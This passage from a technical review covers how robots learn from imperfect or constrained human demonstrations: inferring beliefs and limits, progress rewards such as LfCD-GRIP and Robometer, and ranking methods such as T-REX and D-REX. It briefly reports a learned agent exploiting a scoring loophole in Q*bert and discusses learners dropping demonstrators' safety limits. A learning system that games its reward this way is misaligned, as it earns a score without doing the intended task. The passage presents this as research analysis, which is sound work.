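The average uses the dynamics the person believes in, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. Inverse reinforcement learning normally fixes the dynamics and searches for R. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks with known rewards and search for the believed dynamics. They can then use the believed dynamics to infer the reward in a new task.

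One known task is not enough to identify what a person believes their actions do. If the only target is the top right corner of a grid, a belief that every action leads to that corner can explain anything the person does. Using several targets rules this out. One experiment simulated a user who had mixed up the four direction buttons in a 7-by-7 grid. The estimate of the user's confusion became more accurate as the number of targets grew. With that estimate, inverse reinforcement learning recovered accurate rewards from the user's misguided attempts. It failed to do so under the assumption that the user understood the buttons. Inferring the rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

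Twelve people then played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Using the method, the researchers estimated that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, the computer used this estimate to calculate, at each moment, where the player expected an action to lead, then took the action that would actually come closest to that result. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (both p < 0.0001). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

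This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held a false belief. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might have played the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the true dynamics may plan with a simpler version because the full one is too much to compute. The distinction hardly matters for helping someone land, but it would matter for a robot deciding whether to explain the controls or take over the parts that need quick reactions. When the researchers inferred unknown rewards, they used only simulated users.

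### Hard limits

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) also assume a known reward, but look for things the demonstrator never does. They assume that people choose Boltzmann-rationally among the routes that the constraints allow. Adding a constraint removes some routes and makes the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint removes the most probability without excluding anything a demonstrator did.

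Suppose the robot at the ramp assumes that each step lowers the reward by 0.1 and that nothing else matters. A person who can use both routes should then be e², or about 7.4, times as likely to take the stairs as the ramp, so the probability of taking the ramp is 12 percent. If the person cannot use the stairs, that probability is 100 percent. Ten trips by the ramp are therefore more than a billion times as likely if the person cannot use the stairs than if they can.

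The robot is so confident only because it ruled out a dislike of stairs when it fixed the reward. It also cannot tell whether the demonstrator is unable to use the stairs or forbidden to. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behavior that is "infeasible or prohibited", and give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both limits alike, but a learner with a stronger engine should keep the speed limit and drop the acceleration limit.

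Their experiment with people suggests a way to obtain a trustworthy reward. They first estimated the reward from people walking across an empty floor, then collected walks from 16 volunteers with an obstacle in the way. The method detected the obstacle, although it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. A robot could similarly watch the ramp user on flat ground before interpreting what they do near stairs.

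In a simulated grid, the method failed to detect that a diagonal move was forbidden because the move led away from the goal, so nobody would have made it. A limit affects behavior only if the person would otherwise have crossed it. The method also cannot learn a constraint unless every demonstration respects it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise describes the method as assuming valid demonstrations and known rewards.

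### Goals and competence together

People who try something and fail reveal more about their abilities than people who avoid it. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) had a person and a robot shop together. Only the person knew the shopping list, and they could not share it with the robot. Each was unable to pick up certain items. The robot estimated both the person's goal and their capability, defined as the probability that an action they attempt will succeed.

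The robot estimates this probability by counting successes and failures. If it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for picking up a jar, the estimate is 50 percent. After the person drops the jar three times, the estimate falls to 20 percent. Dropping the jar is also evidence that the person wanted it, whereas they may not want a jar they walk past. Both partners could also fail deliberately to show what they couldn't do. In a study with 28 people, this approach earned higher rewards, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more.

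The approach requires the robot to see what the person attempted as well as what happened. In the ramp example, the person never tries the stairs, so the robot has no attempts to count.

In a more recent method from Merker and colleagues, the robot asks for new demonstrations when a feature, such as the distance to a laptop, varies too much. The method gives each feature one rationality value for the original demonstrations and another for the requested ones, but fits a single reward to both sets. The robot can then treat early variation in the distance as a lapse in attention rather than as indifference to the laptop. However, the robot gives the requested feature a high rationality value because it asked about it, without checking that the person was able to do better.

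*Rational Inverse Reasoning* models two kinds of competence separately, how sensibly the demonstrator chose a plan and how well they carried it out, so poor execution need not count against a sensible plan. The system learns from one to three demonstrations. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration, and 28 points higher with three, than that of systems in which a vision-language model (a neural network that handles images and text) does the planning. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the model of competence contributed. The system also evaluates people's actions against a planner that picks, moves and places objects, so it may treat a limit that the planner lacks as a choice.

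Given enough labeled behavior, the method in *Supervised Reward Inference* approaches the best possible guess about the reward, provided that new demonstrators behave like those in the training data. If half the ramp users in that data cannot climb stairs, the method can learn that a new ramp user has a 50% chance of being unable to climb them. It cannot determine whether a particular ramp user is able to, and the 50% estimate would be wrong in a rehabilitation clinic, where the proportion is different.

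### Small errors about ability

A small error about a person's abilities can make a robot misread their preferences. Suppose a person can climb the stairs but has a 3 percent chance of falling, and a fall would be as bad for them as 1,000 extra steps. The stairs take 10 steps, and the risk of falling is equivalent to another 30 on average, so the person sensibly takes the 30-step ramp. A robot that assumes they never fall will infer that they dislike stairs, and may avoid stairs itself even though it can climb them safely.

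Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a much more general result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart. If the assumed dynamics differ at all from those the demonstrator faced, even slightly and for only one action in one state, no standard method can guarantee a bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

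One of their examples is a grid on which the demonstrator slips. An attempt to move right leads straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. Here are two rewards that such a demonstrator could have:

| Result of trying to move right | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Up and right | 1 | 2 |
| Down and right | 1 | 2 |
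| Average if the agent slips | 1 | 1 |
| Result if it never slips | 1 | −1 |

If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, and straight moves up or down earn nothing, a demonstrator that slips behaves identically under both rewards. A learner that never slips should go right under the first and left under the second, but it could not work out which to do from any number of the demonstrator's examples.

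This is a worst case, and the second reward is strange, since few people want to go diagonally but hate going straight. Skalse and Abate note that excluding such rewards might restore a guarantee, as long as the true reward isn't one of them. The assumption that the penalty for stairs is a certain number of steps plus a fixed dislike also excludes some rewards, and this is why the scenes with the ramp were informative.

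They also point out that Boltzmann-rational inference tolerates any error in β, which represents how consistently people choose, when the observer knows the whole policy. A robot can therefore be wrong about β and still rank policies correctly, but this tolerance doesn't extend to errors about what people's actions do.

### Infants and the light box

Psychologists have asked whether very young children can tell a constraint from a choice. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light box by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her do it with her hands occupied holding a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 69 percent of the infants who had seen her hands free used their heads to turn on the light, compared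 with 21 percent of the others.

The researchers concluded that the infants had considered what else the adult could have done. If she used her head even though her hands were free, she presumably had a reason. If her hands were occupied, she had no better option, so an infant with free hands could ignore the odd movement. A robot that reasoned this way would follow a person up the ramp if that person could have climbed the stairs instead. If the person couldn't climb, the robot would take the stairs.

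Later experiments support simpler explanations. Paulus, Hunnius and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation in Infancy*, pointed out that infants put their hands on the table to support themselves when they lean forward, so they could match the movement of the adult with free hands but not that of the adult with the blanket. The researchers tested 95 infants in five conditions that varied whether the infants could match the movement and whether it looked efficient. Whether the infants could match the movement explained more of their imitation than efficiency did. On this account, the infants were doing something closer to checking whether they could make the movement than to reasoning about the adult's intentions.

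Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suggested in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* that the blanket had distracted the infants. They reversed the original result by changing how eye-catching the surroundings were. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) still argued that reasoning about efficiency plays a role, but added a social explanation. They found that infants copied an odd action only if the adult had addressed them while demonstrating it, as if teaching them something.

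The original experiment therefore doesn't establish that 14-month-olds distinguish inability from unwillingness. Covering the adult's hands changed what she could do, what the infants could copy and what they looked at, so, as with the ramp, several explanations predicted the same result.

### Evidence that separates the two

The most direct test is to change the scene so that the explanations predict different behavior. An engineer could lengthen the ramp, put something valuable upstairs or make the stairs safer with a handrail. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned from behavior in environments with sufficiently different dynamics can carry over to new ones, even if the behavior doesn't determine the reward completely. Adding scenes may not be enough, since ten buildings with short ramps would leave the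 same question open as one. The handrail is useful because it makes climbing easier without changing what is upstairs, so a person who starts to use the stairs was probably avoiding the effort or danger of climbing.

Comparing demonstrators with different limits can also help. If people who climb easily use the stairs while wheelchair users take the ramp, there is probably nothing wrong with the stairs. If athletes avoid them too, the robot should look for a reason that might apply to it, such as the sleeping baby. The comparison works only if the demonstrators want roughly the same things and don't all share the same limit. Many recordings made with the same joystick, for example, would not show whether a slow movement was deliberate or caused by the joystick.

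The robot can also ask people to compare behavior that they can't perform, as with the tilted coffee cup. Here it can show itself delivering the shopping by the stairs and by the ramp, and ask which they prefer. Someone who cannot climb stairs can still choose them, and a parent worried about waking the baby can choose the ramp.

The wording matters, because the answer to "Which way would you go?" would again depend on the person's own limits. The person also has to know what the robot can do. Someone who has nearly fallen on those stairs may choose the ramp because they expect the robot to fall too, so the robot should first show that it can climb them safely.

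## Rewarding progress so that a stronger learner finds its own way

Finding out why a person took the ramp can require new scenes or questions. If a task ends in a recognizable goal, an engineer can avoid much of this work by taking from each demonstration only how close each state was to the end. The learner earns a reward for getting closer and works out the movements itself. In October 2025, Li and colleagues built a method on this idea for constrained demonstrators, such as the person who steers a robot arm with a joystick and can use only some of its actions.

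### Why imitation copies the restriction

Suppose a person must cross a ten-by-ten grid from the top left corner to the bottom right and can move only along rows and columns. They follow the top row and then the right-hand column, which takes 18 steps. A learner that can also move diagonally needs only nine.

Behavior cloning would not find the diagonal, because every recorded action is a step right or down. GAIfO would not find it either, because no demonstrated step changes the row and the column at once, so a diagonal step earns little reward. It penalizes a smooth sweep of the joystick-controlled arm for the same reason. Torabi and colleagues proved that training a policy on the reward GAIfO infers amounts to minimizing a measure of the difference between the learner's transitions and the demonstrator's, so the better the method works, the more closely the learner keeps to rows and columns.

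### Progress that several bodies share

Rewarding progress requires measuring how far along a task is. Torabi and colleagues criticized earlier methods that compared the learner with a demonstration at the same time step, since every demonstration then had to reach each stage at the same moment, which isn't possible for bodies that work at different speeds.

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) lines up videos without this requirement. In the paper's example of putting five pens in a cup, a human hand may scoop up all five at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time, but both start with the pens outside the cup and end with them inside it.

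Their method trains a neural network φ that turns each video frame into a list of 32 numbers. Training takes a frame from one video, finds the frames most similar to it in another video, and then looks for the frames in the first video that are most similar to those. If the search starts at frame 20 and leads back to frame 26, the loss is 6², or 36. The network can lower this loss by giving similar numbers to frames from the same stage of the task, whichever body appears in them. The reward is then

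r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average list for the final frames of all the videos and κ keeps the values in a convenient range. The learner pays this cost at every step until it reaches the goal, so a quick route usually costs less than a slow one.

Zakka and colleagues tested the reward on a simulated sweeping task with four bodies: a gripper and three sticks of different lengths. The longest stick could sweep all three objects at once, and its demonstrations averaged 48 steps, compared with 111 for the gripper. The researchers held out each body in turn and trained it with a reward learned from the other three. The held-out bodies learned better with this reward than with three other learned rewards. When the longest stick was held out, every demonstrator was slower than the learner, which comes close to the joystick problem. But they measured how much the stick swept, not whether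 it finished sooner than its demonstrators. They also learned a reward from real videos of people and used it to train a simulated arm, but did not train a real robot.

XIRL assumes that every video shows a success. A follow-up, *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024), uses human feedback to learn rewards from videos that may include unsuccessful attempts.

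### Counting the steps that remain

Another way to measure progress is to count how many steps of the demonstration remain. Lee, Szot and colleagues, in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, introduced a reward of this kind in 2021. In a demonstration of T steps, the state at step t gets a goal proximity of

f(s_t) = δ^(T − t)

where δ is slightly below 1. The goal itself has a proximity of 1. With a δ of 0.95, the state one step earlier has 0.95, and the start of the 18-step path has 0.95¹⁸, or 0.40. A neural network learns these values, and the reward for each step is the increase in proximity, f(s′) − f(s).

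This reward does not depend on actions, so the learner can move between demonstrated states in any way. However, the network might accidentally give a high value to a state that no demonstration contains, and the learner would exploit the error. The older method guards against this by also training the network to output 0 for the states that the learner visits. On the grid, this penalizes the shortcut, because the first diagonal step takes the learner from a proximity of 0.40 to about 0, which gives a reward of −0.40.

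### Filling in the gaps

Li and colleagues' method, LfCD-GRIP, keeps the proximity reward but gives better values to some states off the demonstrated path. If the learner leaves the path and later reaches the goal, the states it passed through lie on a route from the point where it left to the goal, so their values should fall between the values of those two points.

The method first decides which values to trust by running the network several times on the same state, each time with different parts randomly switched off (dropout), and measuring how much the outputs vary. A state counts as reliable if its variance is no higher than the highest variance among the demonstrated states. As training continues, more states pass this test and can serve as end points for new routes, so the reliable region can spread outward from the demonstrations. However, low variance only means that the outputs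 agree, and they might agree on a value near 0 for a state that the network has often learned to score as 0.

For the states between two reliable ones on the learner's own trajectory, the method sets the target

f̂ = δ^ρ, with ρ = ρ_start + (t / T_sub) × (ρ_end − ρ_start)

where T_sub is the number of steps between the two reliable states, t is the number taken so far, and ρ converts a proximity back into a number of demonstrated steps from the goal. On the diagonal, ρ falls from 18 to 0 in nine steps. After four steps it is 10, so the target is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The older method pushed the same state toward 0. States that do not lie between two reliable ones still get a target of 0.

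Early in training, the method replaces all the filled-in targets with 0. It then replaces them at random, less and less often, until it uses them all. When Li and colleagues left out this gradual masking on a picking task, the network relied too soon on poor estimates and the learner failed to complete the task. The method also can't fill in a route the learner has never taken, so the learner has to cross a gap once by exploring before the states in it can gain any value.

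### Where the preference for speed comes from

The proximity reward does not by itself favor short paths. Each state's proximity is added when the learner arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so everything cancels except the two ends:

[f(s₁) − f(s₀)] + [f(s₂) − f(s₁)] + … + [f(s_T) − f(s_T−1)] = f(s_T) − f(s₀)

In the example, this is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 for every path that reaches the goal, however many steps it takes. The preference for speed has to come from something else, such as a time limit or a discount factor. The table compares the two paths with and without a discount factor of 0.99. It assumes that the older method gives a proximity of exactly 0 to every state on the diagonal except the two ends.

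| Path and method | Reward for first step | Total, no discount | Total, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated path, either method | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.547 |
| Diagonal, older method | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.526 |
| Diagonal, LfCD-GRIP | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.575 |

Without a discount, even the older method gives the diagonal the same total as the demonstrated path. But it takes away 0.40 at the first step and returns it only at the goal, which discourages a learner that hasn't yet learned the route from taking the diagonal. With the discount, the diagonal is worth less than the demonstrated path under the older method and more under LfCD-GRIP. The margin is small and shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1. Li and colleagues' list of training settings omits the discount factor they used for the policy.

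An engineer could instead penalize the learner for every step. Li and colleagues tried this with the older method in a maze. The method averaged 112 steps without a penalty, and 112, 111 and 119 steps with penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per step. LfCD-GRIP averaged 101 in the same comparison. A penalty lowers the total reward for long routes, but it does not make the first step of an untried shortcut look any better. It can also encourage the learner to fail quickly if failed attempts end early.

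### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

Li and colleagues tested the method with four random seeds on each task. They mainly measured the average number of steps per attempt, counting a failed attempt as the maximum length, so the average reflects both speed and reliability.

Their grid was larger than the one in the example. The only demonstration took 32 steps, and the shortest route for a learner that could move diagonally took 24. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, and no other method beat the demonstrator. When the researchers pretrained the network on the demonstration for ten rounds instead of two, LfCD-GRIP's average rose to 33.5, longer than the demonstration. Extra pretraining may lower the variance on demonstrated states so much that few new states count as reliable.

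In the maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the learner's acceleration and needed 264 steps on average. Learners trained with LfCD-GRIP needed 100, and those trained with the older proximity method needed 113. (The appendix gives slightly different figures, 101 or 103 for LfCD-GRIP and 112 or 113 for the proximity method.) The older method therefore saved 151 steps, compared with 164 for LfCD-GRIP. The difference is probably small because the walls leave few shortcuts, so the learner mostly has to cover the same ground faster. Filling in values matters more on the grid, where the best route goes outside the demonstrated states.

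The maze results also showed that using stronger actions is not enough to reach the goal reliably. GAIfO's and LfCD-GRIP's learners both exceeded the demonstrator's limit at every step, but GAIfO's reached the goal in only 51 percent of attempts, while LfCD-GRIP's always reached it.

A simulated arm learned the pushing and picking tasks from 400 scripted demonstrations of each. The demonstrator had 5 percent of the learner's range of movement for pushing and 10 percent for picking. LfCD-GRIP had the shortest average attempts on both tasks. On the pushing task, cloning and the older proximity method did much worse when the demonstrator's limit was 5 percent than when it was 70 percent, while LfCD-GRIP did well at both levels. A method that ranks demonstrations with different amounts of added noise did not learn the task under tight limits. When the demonstrator and learner had the same limits,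 LfCD-GRIP was competitive with the other methods but not clearly better, as expected if its advantage comes from escaping the restriction.

The last test used a WidowX robot arm, which had to grasp a cube from one of three fixed positions and lift it slightly. People recorded 550 demonstrations in simulation with a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. The researchers also trained the policies in simulation, then moved them to the real arm. The cloned policy took 100 seconds and LfCD-GRIP took 12, which is about eight times as fast, although Li and colleagues describe it as ten times. They don't report the number of real trials or the success rate, so the test shows that the faster movement is possible on a real arm but not how reliable it is.

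### Progress rewards from large pretrained models

LfCD-GRIP learns a separate measure of progress for each task. Other researchers have trained general models that estimate progress from a video and a written instruction, so a robot can practice a task nobody has demonstrated. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) lists such rewards among four components that robot learning still lacks.

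In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate task progress from video and use its estimates as a reward. They label frame t of a T-frame video as t/T, or as 0 if the instruction describes a different task. Successful demonstrations contain no examples of lost progress, so the researchers create some by playing part of a video backward. A robot that had picked up a cup now seems to drop it, and the model learns to lower its estimate. With an hour of practice on this reward, a pair of real arms raised its average success on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. A person still had to reset the scene and signal each success.

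In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on over a million recordings of humans and 21 kinds of robot. Many recordings show failures, which have no progress labels, so the model also learns to judge which of two videos better completes the task. The researchers tested how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where a score of 1 is a perfect ranking. It scored 0.31 when trained on progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with the failures added too. On a real arm, 45 minutes of practice with rewards from this model raised an existing policy's success on one task from 20 to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for an earlier reward model.

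Both models discard the demonstrator's overall pace. If one person takes 100 seconds with a joystick and another takes 10 by hand, the labels t/T run from 0 to 1 in both videos. Robometer also reduces each video to eight frames, so its comparisons can't treat length as a sign of quality. Ignoring overall pace should suit a learner that is faster than its demonstrators, but the experiments measured whether robots completed the tasks, not whether they did so faster than the people in the videos.

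How a system converts progress into reward also affects what the robot does. ReWiND gives the robot its estimated progress as reward at every step, adds a bonus for success, and then ends the attempt. A robot that holds still at a progress of 0.9 for 50 steps collects a reward of 45, so the bonus has to be large enough that finishing yields more than waiting. LfCD-GRIP rewards only increases in progress, so the robot can't accumulate reward by holding still, but it may still avoid a risky last step. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows that, with discounting, rewarding increases is equivalent to rewarding the robot for reaching high progress and staying there.

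For example, suppose a robot is holding a peg above a hole at a progress of 0.95. Inserting the peg would raise progress to 1, but there is a 10 percent chance of dropping it and falling back to 0.30. The average change is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.65, or −0.02, so waiting is better. *Robo-Dopamine* instead gives a reward of 1 for success and adds γf(s′) − f(s) at each step. Over a long attempt, the discounted sum of these additions is about −f(s₀) whatever the robot does. They guide its exploration, but only the reward for success affects which policy is best. Inserting the peg is now better than waiting, and discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one.

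On eight real tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for robots rewarded only for success. In simulation, the two groups' success rates were within about a percentage point of each other. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses estimated progress in the same way.

Labels based on time have another weakness, because time passes even when nothing useful happens. According to *Yuheng* (2026), such labels make models too optimistic about attempts that have stalled or gone backward. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that careful alignment can also produce a long plateau, so a model has to distinguish slow but useful work from no progress at all.

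### When slowness was care

People may also move slowly or take a longer route on purpose. If the middle of the ten-by-ten grid were a newly sown lawn, a person might keep to the paving along two of its sides. The recording would show the same 18 steps as before, and LfCD-GRIP could send the learner straight across the grass. The older method discouraged this by giving low values to states away from the demonstrated path. LfCD-GRIP removes this crude protection because it fills in those values and checks only whether the ends of a route are reliable.

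The learner can also lose the demonstrator's careful pace. Suppose a person carrying a tray takes five steps to reach a row of glasses, ten slow steps to pass them, and five more to reach the table. With a δ of 0.95, the three stretches earn rewards of 0.10, 0.31 and 0.23. The slow stretch earns the most because it took the longest, and a learner that rushes past the glasses collects the same 0.31 in less time.

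Li and colleagues do not list this problem among their method's limitations. They write that the method needs a task with a clear end state, and that measuring progress across several tasks with different goals remains difficult. Yet they say their simulated limits stand for robots whose demonstrators work under constrained control "for safety and reliability". The learner can drop such a limit if it only protected an inexperienced operator from mistakes, but not if it protected people standing nearby. The recordings alone may not show why the demonstrator acted as it did, since the same behavior can fit either a limit or a preference. The experiments could not show the harm from dropping a needed limit either, because they measured speed and success but not force or distance from obstacles.

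A progress reward still encourages the learner to take care when carelessness would change the final state. If the goal is a full cup on the table, a learner that spills the coffee on the way has not reached it. But the reward doesn't discourage carelessness that leaves the final state unchanged, such as making noise, frightening a bystander, or risking a collision that happens once in a thousand trips. Models that judge progress from video have further limitations. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer can't directly detect contact forces or an unstable grip, so it may miss a failure until the result is visible. They also did not train it to recognize dangerous states.

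### Putting care back into the reward

The most direct remedy is to add a penalty for whatever the demonstrator was careful to avoid. *ContactRL* (2025) reports an experiment in which a robot learned to reach toward and touch a person. When the robot was rewarded only for reaching, 52 percent of attempts exceeded a force limit of 50 newtons. Adding a penalty for force cut this to 13 percent without making the robot slower, so much of the excess force had served no purpose. Further penalties for jerky movement and for speed close to the person brought it down to 0.2 percent.

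A robot can earn a high task reward while causing this kind of harm. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots learn to roll a patient over. Removing the penalty for force could raise the reward, because the robot pushed much harder on the person's body. Penalties can also discourage contact with objects. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a penalty that grows steeply as a gripper approaches an obstacle, but notes that it does not guarantee safety.

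Such penalties may work better with a reward for progress toward the goal than with one for being near it. *APEX* (2026) compared the two on a humanoid robot that learned to climb onto a high platform. The distance-based reward conflicted with the penalty for contact force, while the progress reward led to successful climbs with much lower peak forces. This is likely because penalizing distance at every step pushes the robot to hurry, while rewarding progress lets it move more gently.

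All of these penalties require someone to know what needs care. People can supply some of this knowledge by judging how the robot acts as well as how far it gets. *Grana* (2026) builds its progress curves partly from judgments of action quality, and Liang and colleagues suggest training Robometer on safety labels. A robot could also show people a fast route and a careful one and ask which they prefer, as with the coffee cup.

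Engineers can prevent some of the confusion when they record the demonstrations. They usually know whether a speed limit came from the joystick or from a safety rule, so they can store the reason and apply the safety rule to the learner as a fixed limit. They can also ask the person to guide the arm by hand a few times. If the person still slows down beside the glasses without the joystick, the learner should probably slow down there too.

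## Ranking, speeding up and practising beyond the demonstrations

A progress reward suits tasks with a recognizable end, such as lifting a cube. A robot that learns to run or play air hockey has no final state to approach, so its reward must come from another source, such as the difference between good and bad demonstrations. A robot that only needs to work faster may not need a reward, because it can carry out the learned behavior at a higher speed. After imitating, a robot can also practice by trial and error to find better ways to do the task.

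### Rewards from rankings

Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, which ties the learner to the demonstrator's level. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, looked instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, needs state-only demonstrations and a ranking of them from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward, and training minimizes

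loss = −Σ log [exp J(better) / (exp J(worse) + exp J(better))]

where J is the total predicted reward of a trajectory and the sum runs over every ranked pair.

Suppose someone ranks three robot runs, A, B and C, from worst to best. If the network gives them totals of 1, 2 and 4, the three pairs add 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05 to the loss, which comes to 0.49. If it swaps the totals of B and C, the loss rises to 2.49.

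The ranking sets no upper limit on the reward. If the runs covered 2, 4 and 6 meters in the same time, a reward that rises with speed would fit the ranking and also favor a 20-meter run that nobody has shown. Reinforcement learning can then search for such a run. But if the robot leaned further forward in the faster runs, a reward for leaning would fit the ranking equally well. T-REX reduces this ambiguity by comparing many short segments. For most of the Atari games tested, it drew 6,000 pairs of segments from 12 demonstrations.

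Those demonstrations came from partly trained agents. T-REX beat the best of them in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they probably overstate what a single run would achieve. The method tolerated mistakes in about 15 percent of the ranked pairs. When trained on recordings of novice human players, it beat the best of them in three of five games.

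### Rankings from added noise

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and demonstrations of similar quality are hard to rank. Later the same year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which generates the rankings automatically. D-REX clones the demonstrator's behavior, then makes the clone act at random in a varying share of its steps, for example 25, 50 or 75 percent. It assumes that more random actions make the behavior worse, ranks the resulting trajectories on that basis, and gives them to T-REX.

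They also proved when a learner is sure to do better than its demonstrator. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, a sufficient condition is

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d measures how far the learner's behavior is from the best behavior. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an e of 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall more than 2 points short of the best possible return. It is therefore easier to guarantee that the learner will beat a poor demonstrator than a good one. Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

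D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. In Q\*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Pong it scored −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, pointed out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not their size. They proved that with three trajectories, its loss always places the middle one's reward halfway between the other two. A middle trajectory with 1 percent noise would then seem as bad as one with 50 percent.

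Their own method first learns a rough reward and policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the results with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve of performance against noise. It then trains a second reward to match the curve. On three simulated bodies, the resulting policies improved on the demonstrations by 141 to 192 percent, compared with 39 to 89 percent for D-REX. A real robot that learned a table tennis stroke this way returned the ball 32 percent faster than in the user's demonstrations, with 40 percent more topspin.

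### A limit that every demonstration shares

These methods assume that behavior that becomes more common with noise is probably bad, and that behavior equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter. This works for a robot that runs too slowly, because noise slows it further. The learned reward therefore favors speed, and the robot can learn to run faster than its demonstrator.

The same reasoning can fail when every demonstration has the same restriction. On the ten-by-ten grid, the demonstrator who could not move diagonally followed the top row and the right-hand column. Only noisy copies of this behavior would sometimes stray into the middle of the grid, so the learned reward would probably be lower there, even though the learner's shortest route crosses those squares. Similarly, if a joystick tilts a coffee cup by the same amount in every run, with or without noise, the robot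 cannot learn from the ranking to hold the cup level. Such a shared restriction may explain why a method based on noise rankings failed to learn the pushing task under tight limits in the tests of LfCD-GRIP.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, noted two further weaknesses. A random action can do great harm or none, depending on when it happens. Noise also produces only some kinds of bad behavior. Adding it to a pouring motion, for instance, makes the pouring shaky but rarely produces a steady pour into the wrong cup.

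*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the differences between people instead of artificial noise. It treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behavior, in unknown proportions that vary from person to person. A classifier learns to predict who produced each recorded action, and the method uses this to estimate the proportions and how likely each action is to be optimal. A person has to label at least one example, because the data alone can't show which kind of behavior is optimal. In simulation, the method worked about as well as training on only the optimal data, even when just 5 to 15 percent of each demonstrator's behavior was optimal. But it assumes that some of the recorded behavior is optimal, so if everyone used the same joystick, it could at most identify the best way to use that joystick.

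### Meeting each demonstrator's own standard

People often stop improving once their behavior is good enough for them, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be satisfied that it didn't crash. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a learner to be acceptable to every demonstrator without finding out each one's standard.

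The engineer lists costs, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation. The learner then tries to beat each demonstration on every cost by a margin. Its shortfall, called the subdominance, is

Σ max(0, α × (learner's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1)

where the sum runs over the costs and each cost can have its own α. The required margin is 1/α. Suppose α is 2 for both costs and a demonstration has a cost of 1 on each. A learner with costs of 0.3 and 0.8 has beaten the first by more than the margin of 0.5, so that term is 0. It has beaten the second by only 0.2, which leaves a shortfall of 0.6. Reinforcement learning lowers the average shortfall over all the demonstrations.

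If the shortfall reaches zero, the learner is at least as good as the demonstration however the demonstrator weighs the costs. Shah and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new demonstrations. If 30 of 100 training demonstrations still fall within the margin on at least one cost, the learner should on average satisfy at least 70 percent of new demonstrators of the same kind. The guarantee requires an optimal solution to the training problem, some mathematical conditions on the costs, and a list of costs that includes everything the demonstrators care about.

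The experiments show why it can help to consider every cost. T-REX earned a nearly perfect return for balancing a pole on a cart, but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had. Compared with another randomly chosen demonstration, T-REX matched or beat a demonstration on every cost only 4 percent as often, while the new method did so about 2.6 times as often.

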